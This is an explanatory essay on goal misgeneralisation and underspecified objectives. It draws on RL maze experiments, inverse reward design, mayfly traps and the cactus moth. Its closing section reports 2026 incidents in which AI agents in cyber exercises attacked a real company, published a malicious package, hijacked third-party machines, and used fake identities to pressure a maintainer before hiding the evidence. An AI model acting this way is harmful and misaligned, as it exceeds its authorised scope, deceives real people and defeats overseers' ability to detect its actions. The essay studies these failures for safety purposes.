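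Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for it much more reliably, and higher percentages helped further. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level. Their agent then found coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never seen one.

### Which goal the agent learns

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner, using progressively larger regions. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese was placed fully at random. But they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner had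 already become unreliable in training.

In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on location. When the test offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to look for the colour more than the shape. This was a failure if the designers wanted the agent to find lines, but the training had never required them to choose between lines and yellow things.

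Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, some with shapes and a colour that no agent had met in training. Shape generally mattered more than colour. A single score for each object, measuring how much an agent favoured it, was also enough to predict the more frequent choice correctly in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores.

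A preference from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded it. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agent learned less about the new features of the second target. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore produce an agent with different preferences. Brown and Young built a simple model of this process that predicted agents' choices well from their training history alone, even for kinds of training sequence not used to fit it. So even when the reward leaves a goal undecided, the outcome need not be random. Their agents operated in 8-by-8 mazes, though, and there is no reason to expect the same model to work for a system trained on much of the internet.

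### Feedback that the agent could see

A capable agent can fail to notice its mistake even after it stops earning points. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one game to the next, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it, although following was not itself rewarded.

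The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, collecting repeated penalties and scoring far below an agent that moved at random. It received its past rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to stop. But during training, a falling score had never been a reason to leave the partner. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost few points because it got stuck rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

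An agent can also create the new setting itself. In another game from the same paper, an agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. Shah and colleagues trained it in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it in games of 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. The training had contained some evidence against the wrong goal, since shields never earned points, but too little. Agents trained in games of 100 steps experienced periods without monsters and learned to switch to apples.

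### Searching for the levels that matter

Adding situations in which the goals call for different behavior may not be enough if those situations are rare in training. Suppose that level 3 of the corridor game makes up 1% of training. An agent that always walks right scores 0.99 on average, out of a possible 1. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best score, it may stop at this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, a policy that fully pursues the proxy goal in the new setting can still count as good enough in training.

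Their alternative changes how training selects its levels. It uses *regret*, the gap between the best expected reward available in a level and what the current policy gets there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where θ is the level, π is the agent's policy, V is expected reward and the maximum runs over all policies π′. The agent that always walks right has a regret of 0 in levels 1 and 2, and a regret of 1 in level 3. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary, usually another program, picks the levels on which the agent's regret is greatest, while the agent tries to make that regret small. The adversary would show this agent level 3 again and again until it turned left. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within some margin ε of the best possible worst-case regret will also come within ε of the best possible reward in the new setting, whatever mixture of levels it meets there.

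The guarantee assumes that the adversary can reach every relevant level and that the reward is correct in all of them. It also assumes a perfect adversary, although a similar guarantee with a looser bound holds for an imperfect one. The researchers tested two methods. One stores high-regret levels and replays them. The other also makes altered copies of the stored levels. Both must estimate regret, which requires knowing the highest reward possible in a level. The researchers either calculated this exactly, which is possible in small mazes, or used the highest reward the agent had obtained in that level.

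In three maze games, they compared these methods with ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture. The share of distinguishing levels in the mixture ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

- **Cheese in the corner.** Ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner unless around 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. Every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares.
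- **Cheese on a dish.** The proxy goal was to reach the dish. Ordinary training already succeeded when the cheese was off the dish in 1% of levels, and regret-based methods coped with rarer cases.
- **Keys and chests.** Only opening a chest earned reward, and each opening used up a key. In most training levels, chests greatly outnumbered keys, so it paid to grab every key. Ordinary training again needed around 10% of levels with the proportions reversed.

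The method that alters levels, combined with exact regret, succeeded in all three games even at 1 in 100,000. With estimated regret, it did worse than ordinary training in the game of keys and chests. An agent that hoards keys rarely gets a high score by luck on levels where chests are scarce, so its best score so far understates what is achievable there, and the regret estimate is too low. The adversary then rarely chooses the levels that the agent most needs.

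When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the methods failed unless the alterations could create some. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun would not have been enough for ordinary training in two of these mazes, so a percentage that is safe for one task may not be safe for another. The search also covers only variations that somebody has made possible. For example, an adversary that can only move the cheese will find a maze with the cheese out of the corner, but it cannot repaint the doors.

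### Language models

Something similar can happen without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model from 2021, ten written examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. It then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" Because every example had two unknowns, the examples fit both always asking a question first and asking only when necessary.

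It is harder to show that ambiguity caused a failure when a model has been trained on more data. Researchers can check that a coin was in the same place in all 100,000 levels, but no one can check everything that a large language model has learned from. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it was trained mostly on innocent questions, where an informative answer is also harmless. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded the shoplifting advice too, in which case the feedback caused the failure.

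*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of the code example in present-day agents built on language models, where human feedback may reward work that looks correct instead of a completed task. During a long task, even a small difference between the two can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. One proposed safeguard scores an agent's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. According to the review, the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where each step can be checked separately. An agent pursuing the wrong objective may still score well, because each step in a long series may look fine.

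### Mayflies on asphalt

Natural selection leaves goals undecided in the same way, and biologists have studied what happens when the possible goals stop leading to the same behavior. Pelletier and Coltman's *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* (2018) describes an *evolutionary trap* as a mismatch between a cue and an organism's response to it. Human activity changes the surroundings so that a cue that used to lead to a good outcome now leads to a bad one. The magnetic bacteria were partly a philosophers' example, but mayflies fall into such a trap in large numbers.

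Mayflies grow up in water, and the adults live only briefly, mating in swarms and laying their eggs on the surface of streams and lakes. They also lay eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads, where all the eggs die. A single female may carry 6,000 to 9,000 eggs. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) investigated this behaviour in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* and suspected that polarised light was the cause. Light reflected off a smooth horizontal surface such as water vibrates mostly horizontally, and many water insects can detect this.

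The researchers worked beside a mountain creek near Budapest, where a road runs a few metres from the water. They laid one-by-two-metre test surfaces on the road, rearranged them at random, and counted the mayflies that landed on a ten-centimetre square of each in 30 seconds. In fourteen counts on one evening in May 1996, 530 mayflies landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil.

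Black plastic differs from the other surfaces in several ways, so the researchers had to rule out other explanations. The surfaces were equally warm, and the black and white plastic were made of the same material, so smell is an unlikely cause. Darkness alone was not enough either. A matt black cloth was about as dark as the plastic, but in five counts of a second species, 241 mayflies landed on the plastic and only 1 on the cloth. The plastic differed from the cloth in how much of its reflected light was polarised, 55% against 9%. A slightly shiny black cloth, at 15%, attracted an intermediate number. The swarm followed the plastic when the researchers carried it horizontally, but the mayflies did not swarm around it when it was held upright and the polarisation was no longer horizontal.

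Dry asphalt polarised about 31% of the light, and wet asphalt about 51%. The creek's polarisation varied a great deal from one patch of ripples to the next, so the road's signal was more uniform than the water's. The road also had open sky above it, which mayflies need for mating, and its warmth kept them active for about 15 minutes longer. The counts show that polarised light is the cue, but not how much each of these advantages adds, because they compared plastic with cloth and foil rather than a road with a stream. A later field test, *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*, supports the same explanation. Smooth black plastic again attracted the most mayflies, while a dark surface with the microscopic texture of a rose petal, which polarises light only weakly, attracted almost none.

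The rules "lay eggs on water" and "lay eggs on whatever polarises light horizontally" had nearly always produced the same number of offspring. The exceptions were natural tar pits and asphalt seeps, which also attracted and killed insects. They were presumably too rare to matter, like a level 3 that turns up once in 100,000 corridor games.

### Who bears the harm

A trap harms the organism that follows the cue and an invasion harms others, but both can occur in the same event. Pelletier and Coltman give the cane toad's effect on Australian snakes and lizards as an example of a trap. The toad was the invader, and the predators that ate it misread a cue.

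An AI agent that misgeneralizes goes wrong as a mayfly does, but the harm often falls on someone else, as in an invasion. This affects how the mistake gets corrected. Mayflies that avoid roads leave more offspring, so selection works against the error, though perhaps too slowly to save the population. The agent that followed the wrong partner lost only points, and once training is over, losing points no longer changes the agent. If such an agent damages a stranger's computers, its behavior stays the same until somebody notices the damage, traces it to the agent and persuades the developer to retrain it.

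## What a designer leaves unsaid

Australia has no native cacti. European settlers introduced 29 species of prickly pear, a group of cacti with flat, fleshy pads, and nine became pests. People planted prickly pear as hedges and fed it to cattle in droughts, which helped it spread. By 1925 it had overrun some 24 million hectares of Queensland and New South Wales, an area about the size of the United Kingdom, and was gaining 320,000 hectares a year. Cutting and burning did little. Poison worked but was dangerous, and between 1912 and 1932 people used some three million kilograms of arsenic and acid mixtures.

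The authorities turned to biological control, which means releasing an organism to suppress a pest or weed. From 1920 their entomologists identified 150 insect species that live on prickly pears, imported 52 for testing and successfully released 12. The most famous is the cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, a South American species whose caterpillars hollow out the pads.

In Australia, "eats prickly pear" and "eats the weed" referred to practically the same plants, so nobody had to say which they wanted. Training didn't settle whether the parcel robot's goal was the post room or the green door, because the post room always had the green door. People who choose or write a goal similarly leave out distinctions that the intended setting doesn't require them to make.

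In that setting the moth was very successful. Over four years, more than 200 workers pinned almost two billion egg sticks, each holding 50 to 100 eggs, onto the plants. Few later programmes have released insects on a similar scale. By 1928 the caterpillars had destroyed some infestations of several hundred hectares, and in 1936 an official report declared the menace overcome. The programme cost about £240,000 and brought land worth about £10 million back into use. The moth was not solely responsible, because officials had estimated in 1929 that a cochineal insect was already achieving "50 percent control".

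### The moth among native cacti

In 1957 officials brought the moth to Nevis, a small Caribbean island where prickly pears were taking over pasture. The main target was a native species, so they knew the moth would eat native cacti and wanted it to. But they did not need to say anything about cacti on other islands or the American mainland to achieve their purpose.

By 1962 people had taken the moth to Antigua and Montserrat. *The Status of Cactoblastis cactorum* (Zimmermann, Pérez Sandi y Cuen and Bello Rivera, 2005) traces its later route: it spread unaided to St Kitts, somebody introduced it illegally to the US Virgin Islands, and it then reached Puerto Rico, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Cuba. It turned up in Florida in 1989, more likely brought by the plant trade than carried by storms. Between 1981 and 1993, inspectors in Miami caught 17 consignments of infested cacti, 14 of them from one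 nursery in the Dominican Republic.

On the mainland, most prickly pears are not weeds. By one estimate, the moth threatens 79 native species there, 51 of which grow only in Mexico, where prickly pear is also a crop. The moth has spread west to Texas and north to North Carolina, according to *Reproductive Biology and Rearing Improvements of Apanteles opuntiarum*, a study of a wasp that might control it. When the moth reached two Mexican islands in 2006, the government set baited traps, released sterile moths and removed host plants.

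The Florida semaphore cactus, a tree-like relative of the prickly pears, is in particular danger. It grows wild at only two sites in the Florida Keys, and the Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2013) lists it as endangered. *Prospects for the long-term persistence of a severely endangered plant, Consolea corallicola* (Stiling, Duquesnel and Fox, 2025) names rot and rising seas as threats in addition to the moth.

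The losses so far are smaller than the Australian success might suggest. *Control and persistence of native Opuntia on Nevis and St. Kitts* (Pemberton and Liu, 2007) reports no extinctions on the two islands 50 years after the moth's release. *The influence of herbivory and weather on the vital rates of two closely related cactus species* (Sauby and colleagues, 2017) describes a five-year survey in Florida that found the moth on only 11 of 106 plants of one native prickly pear. The Australian collapse followed the release of billions of eggs into a country where the moth had few enemies. The moth did less damage to the cacti in South Africa, where baboons, rodents and insects ate it.

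This evidence is reassuring about common cacti but much less so about rare ones. Zimmermann and colleagues judged the moth's long-term effect on most small Caribbean prickly pears to be severe. They did not have time to search for the rarer species, some of which nobody has reported for years. The plant in the Florida survey was also a different species from the one the moth had devastated in Australia.

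The cactus moth is not typical of biological control. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, reviewed 512 organisms released against weeds and found that only four were known to have reduced populations of other plants, with the moth the worst of the four. All the seriously affected plants belonged to the same genus as the intended target, so nearly all the serious harm on record came from organisms attacking plants similar to the weed they were released to control.

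### A written reward as evidence

The moth's success in Australia showed outsiders that people valued it in a place with no native cacti to lose. Those people could have cared a great deal about native cacti or not at all.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this way of reading a success into a method for robots. They call the reward function a designer writes a *proxy*. The robot treats the proxy as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environment she wrote it for, rather than as the definition of its goal.

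The method describes each route ξ that the robot might take by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass cells it crosses. A list of weights w says how many points each feature is worth, so the reward for a route is wᵀφ(ξ), the sum of each feature times its weight. The true weights are w\*, the written ones are w̃, and the environment the designer had in mind is M̃. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in M̃:

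P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)]).

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is the average over the routes that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃. The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and at high values she nearly always writes one of the best available. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some set of weights w is the true one:

P(w = w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w).

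P(w) is the robot's belief before it reads the proxy, and φ̃ is the average feature list for a robot following w̃ in M̃. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written, so that the proxies' probabilities sum to one.

Suppose Alice writes a reward for a robot that crosses her yard. The robot can take four steps on dirt or two on grass, and the yard has no lava. Each step subtracts 1 point. The robot is unsure whether a grass cell subtracts 2 more points and whether a lava cell subtracts 10 more. This gives four candidate rewards, all equally likely at first, and Alice could have written any of them. She writes the one that penalizes grass but not lava.

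Let β = 1, and assume that the robot always takes the best route under the written reward. Under Alice's reward, it takes the dirt route, which is worth −4 under every candidate true reward. Without the grass penalty, it would have crossed the grass, which is worth −6 if the true reward penalises grass and −2 if it does not. If the true reward penalises grass, the probability that Alice writes this reward is e⁻⁴ / (2e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻⁶), or about 0.44. If it does not, the probability is e⁻⁴ / (2e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻²), or about 0.06. The 2s appear because two of the four possible proxies penalise grass and two do not. The true penalty for lava does not affect either probability because the yard has no lava.

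The robot then goes somewhere new, where it can take a three-step shortcut that includes one lava cell or a nine-step detour on dirt.

| Candidate true reward | Probability after reading Alice's reward | Value of the shortcut | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs extra, lava does not | 0.44 | −3 | −9 |
| Grass and lava both cost extra | 0.44 | −13 | −9 |
| Neither costs extra | 0.06 | −3 | −9 |
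| Lava costs extra, grass does not | 0.06 | −13 | −9 |

The robot is now 88% sure that Alice minds grass, up from 50%. It is still 50% sure that she minds lava, even though she wrote a zero for it, because a zero and a heavy penalty would have produced the same behaviour in her yard.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. A robot that takes Alice's reward literally uses the shortcut, and so does an uncertain robot that maximises average reward, since the shortcut averages −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot compare each route's worst case across weights drawn from its updated beliefs. The worst case is −13 for the shortcut and −9 for the detour, so a robot that plans this way takes the detour.

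The tests of the method used grid maps. The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps added 5% lava. A robot using the method entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw only a list of 50 numbers for each cell. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The robot using the method had a harder inference to make, because it had to use a weighted sum of the raw numbers to explain behaviour planned on the labels.

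In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in the design environment but different readings for lava. The robot went to the target where their readings matched.

The method requires the robot to know which environment the designer had in mind and to have prior beliefs that already allow for the missing penalty. The 50% for lava came from the prior, and a robot that had never considered that lava might carry a penalty would have crossed it. The researchers also assumed that rewards are simple weighted sums and that designers' mistakes are not systematically biased.

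### When omitted things pay for the rest

A designer can also omit something that is present all along, unlike the lava, which was absent from Alice's yard. If the omitted thing shares resources with the things the objective mentions, an optimiser can score higher by using it up. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this does unlimited damage.

In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes. Their example is a system that recommends online content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers include only revenue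 and engagement in the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is very hard to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7. Their squares add up to exactly 100, and utility, the sum of the four values, is 16. The system raises revenue and engagement by taking resources from diversity and well-being. When all four reach 5, utility is 20, the highest possible. But the objective counts only revenue and engagement, so the system keeps going until those two reach about 7.1 and the others reach zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than before the system was switched on.

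Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its goal includes.

That need not be a disaster, but their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. First, for any chosen level of utility, however low, the possible states that are at least that good must form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete objective eventually takes utility below the chosen level.

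An example with two attributes, x and y, shows what happens when the first condition fails. Their sum can be at most zero, and the robot's objective includes only x. If the person's true utility is x + y, the gain in x offsets the loss in y, so the person loses nothing however far the robot raises x. If it is instead −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, each further unit of x is worth less and each further unit taken from y does more harm. Utility is −2 when both attributes are zero, falls to about −148 when x is 5 and y is −5, and has no lower limit.

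The second condition fails whenever omitted attributes cannot fall far. In the recommendation example they stopped at zero, and the overall loss was less than 2 points. For a species of cactus, the lowest value is extinction. The theorem also concerns optimisation that never stops, and the example shows that stopping early can leave people better off. The theorem has little bearing on cases where pursuing the objective happens to help the omitted attributes, because in the model everything competes for the same resources.

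Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, so any gain in the objective is a real gain. Or a person can check at regular intervals and change the objective, for example when all four attributes stand at 5. The second remedy works if the robot does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than the person can respond.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that writing a complete objective for a very capable agent would require a prohibitive amount of information. The designer would need to list many safe outcomes, because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes, each taking perhaps terabytes to describe.

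Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences violate this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. They extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, but their argument that grouping would not help much assumes that if one outcome in a group is out of reach, so are the rest. Their case is therefore strongest for agents that can bring about situations unlike any that people have evaluated.

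### Language-model agents and unspoken rules

An instruction to a language-model agent leaves out far more than a reward function for a grid does. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that a model can be optimal for an incomplete training reward and still fall short on the intended reward. For example, if training rewards only correct answers, a model gets no extra reward for also following the user's constraints.

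Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured what agents do when parts of an instruction are missing. They wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory, then made versions that left out or blurred the goal, the context or the constraints. They tested five models, each with four *harnesses* (the software that manages a model's context and tool use), in a total of 20,160 runs. The table gives the average results when information was left out entirely.

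| Missing from the instruction | Completed the task | Kept to the intended constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish when their prompts left out the goal or context. When the prompts left out constraints, agents finished as often as they did with constraints, so someone who checked only the finished work would not have noticed a problem. The prompts in the 2026 capture-the-flag exercises left out a constraint of this kind because they did not list any permitted systems.

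The 4.7% measures how often the agents' default behaviour matched rules that the task's designers had in mind but had not told them, so it doesn't measure disobedience. The designers had also supplied tools that broke those rules, so the figure probably overstates how often an ordinary omission leads to a violation.

Agents rarely asked questions. Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the average result for the complete instruction. When constraints were missing, this raised the success rate only from 0 to 3.2%. Answers could still be useful. Agents succeeded in about three-quarters of runs when they had all the information, so the small gain suggests that they asked in only about 4% of runs. An agent can notice that it has no goal, but nothing in the instruction shows it that a prohibition is missing.

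*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines instructions that leave the target or extent of an action unclear. It cites a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent that was reportedly working on a staging environment (a copy of a system used for testing) deleted the production database and its backups. The user had meant the work to stay within the staging environment, but the instruction did not enforce this.

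One benchmark has 69 maintenance tasks, each worded 32 ways, with the same files, tools and correct action. Across five combinations of model and harness, the agent affected the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the actions were correct and within bounds. With the vaguest wording, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were. The agents acted on a plausible object they found nearby.

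Some damage occurred even when agents chose the right object. Agents overreached most in tasks involving shared systems, such as those that route traffic or set quotas, where a change made for one service also affects others. As in the recommendation example, agents harmed things that the instruction did not mention but that shared a resource with its target.

Inverse reward design is hard to apply to agents like these, because nobody can list all the environments that a user or developer had in mind. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) keeps the Bayesian approach but uses it to examine the objectives of language models. This could help a developer find out what a model has learned, but it would not help the model work out which rules its user forgot to mention.

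### What caution costs

Making systems careful about everything an instruction leaves out, the natural response to these results, can stop them from acting at all if taken literally. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that might sacrifice a huge amount of something its objective leaves out for a tiny gain in that objective. Running it for any length of time could do harm, so the choice with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately, which achieves nothing.

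Holding omitted attributes constant is a milder rule, but it can have the same effect. In the recommendation example, the system began with all its resources in use, so it cannot raise revenue or engagement if diversity and well-being must stay at 7. The rule prevents both the fall to 14.1 and the rise from 16 to 20. It also requires the robot to hold constant many things that nobody has listed.

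Alice's robot can get stuck too. If it gets 12 points for reaching its destination and there is no detour, the shortcut is worth 12 − 13 = −1 in the worst case. Standing still is worth 0, so the robot stays where it is. It would do the same if the unfamiliar cell were harmless paving, as long as it couldn't rule out that the paving was as bad as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as "a giant pot of gold". They found that it did better when it compared routes with typical behaviour in the design environment rather than with its starting position, but the test maps closely resembled the design maps.

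They expected that asking the designer questions would work better than avoidance, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) develop that idea. Marklund and colleagues consider limiting an agent's capabilities instead. They prove that, under a mild condition, a suitably limited agent with an incomplete objective can do better than one that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes. But the limit also reduces how much good the agent can do, and the theorem does not specify where a developer should set it.

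Biologists face a similar problem. Suckling and Sforza warn that laboratory tests of host range, the set of plants an insect can use, sometimes overstate the danger, so regulators may reject safe insects while the weeds keep doing damage. In Australia in the early 1920s, prickly pear spread over another 320,000 hectares each year while it went uncontrolled.

In tests by Ji and colleagues, the agent that asked more questions overstepped less often but also completed fewer runs safely. DeepSeek-v4, running in the OpenCode harness, asked a question in only 1.7% of runs, completed 36.8% safely and overstepped in 46.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked in 44.5% of runs, completed 21.4% safely and overstepped in 27.0%. Of the runs in which they acted, both completed about 44% safely, so Claude Haiku does not seem to have asked mainly when acting would have been a mistake. The comparison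 is rough because both the models and the harnesses differed. The tests also counted a run that ended with a question as unfinished, although a real user could have answered.

Caution matters most where a mistake is hard to undo. Nobody can recall a moth that has established itself on a continent, while a badly worded report wastes a few minutes of someone's time. The agents barely made this distinction, acting in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production system where a mistake would spread and could not be undone. Ji and colleagues recommend naming the exact target, which takes the user only a few words. For destructive operations, they also propose an operating-system check that blocks the command until someone outside the agent confirms it. This check would work even if neither the user nor the agent noticed that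 the instruction left something out.

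## Agents given a simulated target that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. It found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search had missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

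### Four exercises with an open connection

An outside company called Irregular built all four capture-the-flag exercises, including the one in which Claude Opus 4.7 entered a real company's systems. All four prompts included a statement that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left Claude able to reach the internet. None of the prompts limited where Claude could look for the hidden data, known as the flag.

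Claude worked for 10 to 34 hours per run with no person available to answer questions. Anthropic had removed the filters that normally block cyberattacks, as testers usually do to measure a model's full ability, but the models still had their safety training. Anthropic points out that such exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that the model has left the simulation.

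| Model | What happened to the intended target | What the agent acted on instead | What the agent took it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The agent attacked it at length without finding the flag | A company with nearly the same name | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | It stayed in place | A public software registry | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | It shut down after 24 hours | Machines at nearby addresses | Other contestants' targets in a replica of the internet |
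| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The agent cut it off by mistake | A third party's machine | Part of the exercise |

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of the fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and came across the real company. It downloaded users' records, deleted an account and read chat histories before the real company's system stopped responding. The same mistake happened with the same company in three other runs of the exercise. The model also found accounts there with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind.

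Opus 4.7's written reasoning described a real website with real users, but the model treated the company as part of the exercise because the names matched and the exercise network could reach the site. Its reasoning almost never addressed whether anyone had authorised the attack.

With Claude Mythos 5, the confusion was over a means to the goal. A document in the exercise mentioned that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a certain package from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, but no such package existed. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the simulated user to install it. Anthropic considers it plausible that the exercise's designers intended this solution, but is unsure. If the exercise had been sealed, "PyPI" could only have meant a simulated registry, but Mythos 5 could reach the real one.

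The model settled on this plan within about 70 actions and spent most of the next 1,300 trying to open an account. It looked for an email provider that PyPI would accept, then a phone number, then money to pay for the number. When it finally published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

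Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing to the real registry would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the registry was simulated. Anthropic reports that one of the model's reasons was that the systems gave the year as 2026.

The internal research model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5. It worked on its assigned target as intended until the environment automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. While looking for the missing machine, the model reached the internet. It tested at length whether this internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 potential targets, assumed the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants, and broke into one. More than 450 actions after these attacks began, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

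The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now unsolvable and tried to abort, but another configuration error made the abort command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Eventually it found a third party's machine, decided that the machine was part of the exercise, and used a password stored there to take control of it. It gathered more credentials and read one person's private information before it used up its token budget.

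In every incident except Mythos 5's, the agent reached real systems only after something went wrong with its intended target. Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to stop. Anthropic later found that the internal research model would also abandon its task soon after losing its target if its instructions allowed it to stop. For these two models, part of the problem was that the exercise still required a flag that was impossible to retrieve.

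### An exercise with permitted internet access

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an incident while agents were trying to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and nobody had misinformed them about it. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

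Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people, some of them harmful. UK AISI had not seen a model target real people this way before, though it found no evidence that the attempts caused real-world harm.

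As in the PyPI incident, the agent was still trying to solve a simulated challenge and went outside the simulation to find the answer. But this time it had to deceive people to do so. Anthropic reported in September that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in the company's own four incidents, but in the British case the same model hid evidence of what it had done.

In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. UK AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more creative and transgressive solutions. The faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went beyond that scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

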